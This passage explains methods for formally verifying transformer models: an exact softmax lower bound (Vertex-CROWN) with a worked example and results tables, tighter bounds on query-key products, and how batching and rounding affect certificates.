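Other verifiers keep softmax and calculate a range for each number inside the model, then use these ranges to bound the output. They usually do this by finding linear upper and lower bounds for each non-linear step. Loose bounds cause false alarms, where the tool cannot certify a model that is safe.

*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) gives the exact lower bound for one attention row when only a range is known for each score. In the worst case, the positions with the smallest values have scores at the upper end of their ranges, and the rest have scores at the lower end. Only the cutoff between the two groups is unknown, so a row of K positions takes K + 1 calculations instead of 2ᴷ.

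Suppose three positions have the values −1, 0 and 2, and each score can be anywhere from 0 to 1. There are four possible switching points:

| Scores | Output |
|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.333 |
| (1, 0, 0) | −0.152 |
| (1, 1, 0) | −0.112 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 0.333 |

The exact minimum is −0.152. Bounding each weight separately would give −0.265, a combination that no set of scores can produce.

Rezazadeh and Davoodi prove that no method can improve on this bound if it knows only the separate score ranges. A tighter bound has to use relations between the scores, which a route provides. In the example, an analyst can split the problem into two cases by comparing the first and third positions' scores, without hardening the attention. If the third position scores at least as high as the first, (1, 0, 0) is impossible and the lowest possible output rises to 0.212. If the model is safe whenever the output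 is positive, only the case where the first position scores higher needs further work.

Splitting the inputs into smaller regions can recover such relations too, but it takes much longer. Rezazadeh and Davoodi give these typical times for small attention models:

| Method | Treatment of softmax | Seconds per trial |
|---|---|---|
| CROWN | Linear bounds | 0.1–0.2 |
| Wei-LSE | Convex bounds | 0.06–2.0 |
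| GaLileo-style | Linear bounds designed for softmax | 1.8–19.2 |
| Alpha-CROWN | Linear bounds with optimised slopes | 1.5–3.7 |
| ABCrown-BaB | Splits the problem repeatedly and bounds each part | 268–395 |
| Vertex-CROWN | Exact minimum for the given score ranges | 0.03–0.07 |

Vertex-CROWN is their own verifier, which combines the exact softmax bound with CROWN's bounds for other parts of the model. They tested it on small models that cut images of handwritten digits into patches and treat each patch as a token. The verifier had to prove that the label stays the same when every pixel can change by up to a given amount. Among images that the models classified correctly, it certified these shares:

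| Task | Tokens | Largest pixel change | CROWN | Vertex-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 16 | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| 0 or 1 | 16 | 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| 0 or 1 | 49 | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| All ten digits | 16 | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| All ten digits | 16 | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

The improvement is large for two digits, but even the better verifier certifies few images when there are ten. In a separate test on artificial attention problems, Vertex-Softmax gave tighter bounds than Wei-LSE at every length up to 128 tokens, but neither method certified any case with 32 or more tokens.

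Bounds also become loose before the softmax, where the model multiplies queries by keys. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) tightens the bounds on these products. If q and k both lie between 0 and 1, their product is at most q and also at most k. Earlier verifiers always used the same one of these bounds. For q = 0.9 and k = 0.1, the product is 0.09, so the bound k is close and the bound q is far too high. The smaller of the two is q − max(0, q − k), which contains a ReLU, so the verifier can reuse methods developed for ReLU networks.

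The tests covered ten models that classify the sentiment of a text, including TinyBERT, a compressed version of BERT. Across 1,400 verification tasks, the new bounds were usually tighter than the earlier ones but took longer to compute. The tests checked whether the label stays the same when the vectors for selected words move by a small distance. This could cover replacing a word with a close synonym, but not every prompt a user might write.

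A proof may also assume exact arithmetic that the software does not perform. In Feng and Stiller's experiments, running the same prompts in batches of eight instead of one at a time changed about a third of the outputs of the original Qwen3 models. Batching also changed whether any prompt revealed the secret in one of the 48 combinations involving the retrained models. A certificate for these models would have to specify how the software runs them or allow for rounding differences.
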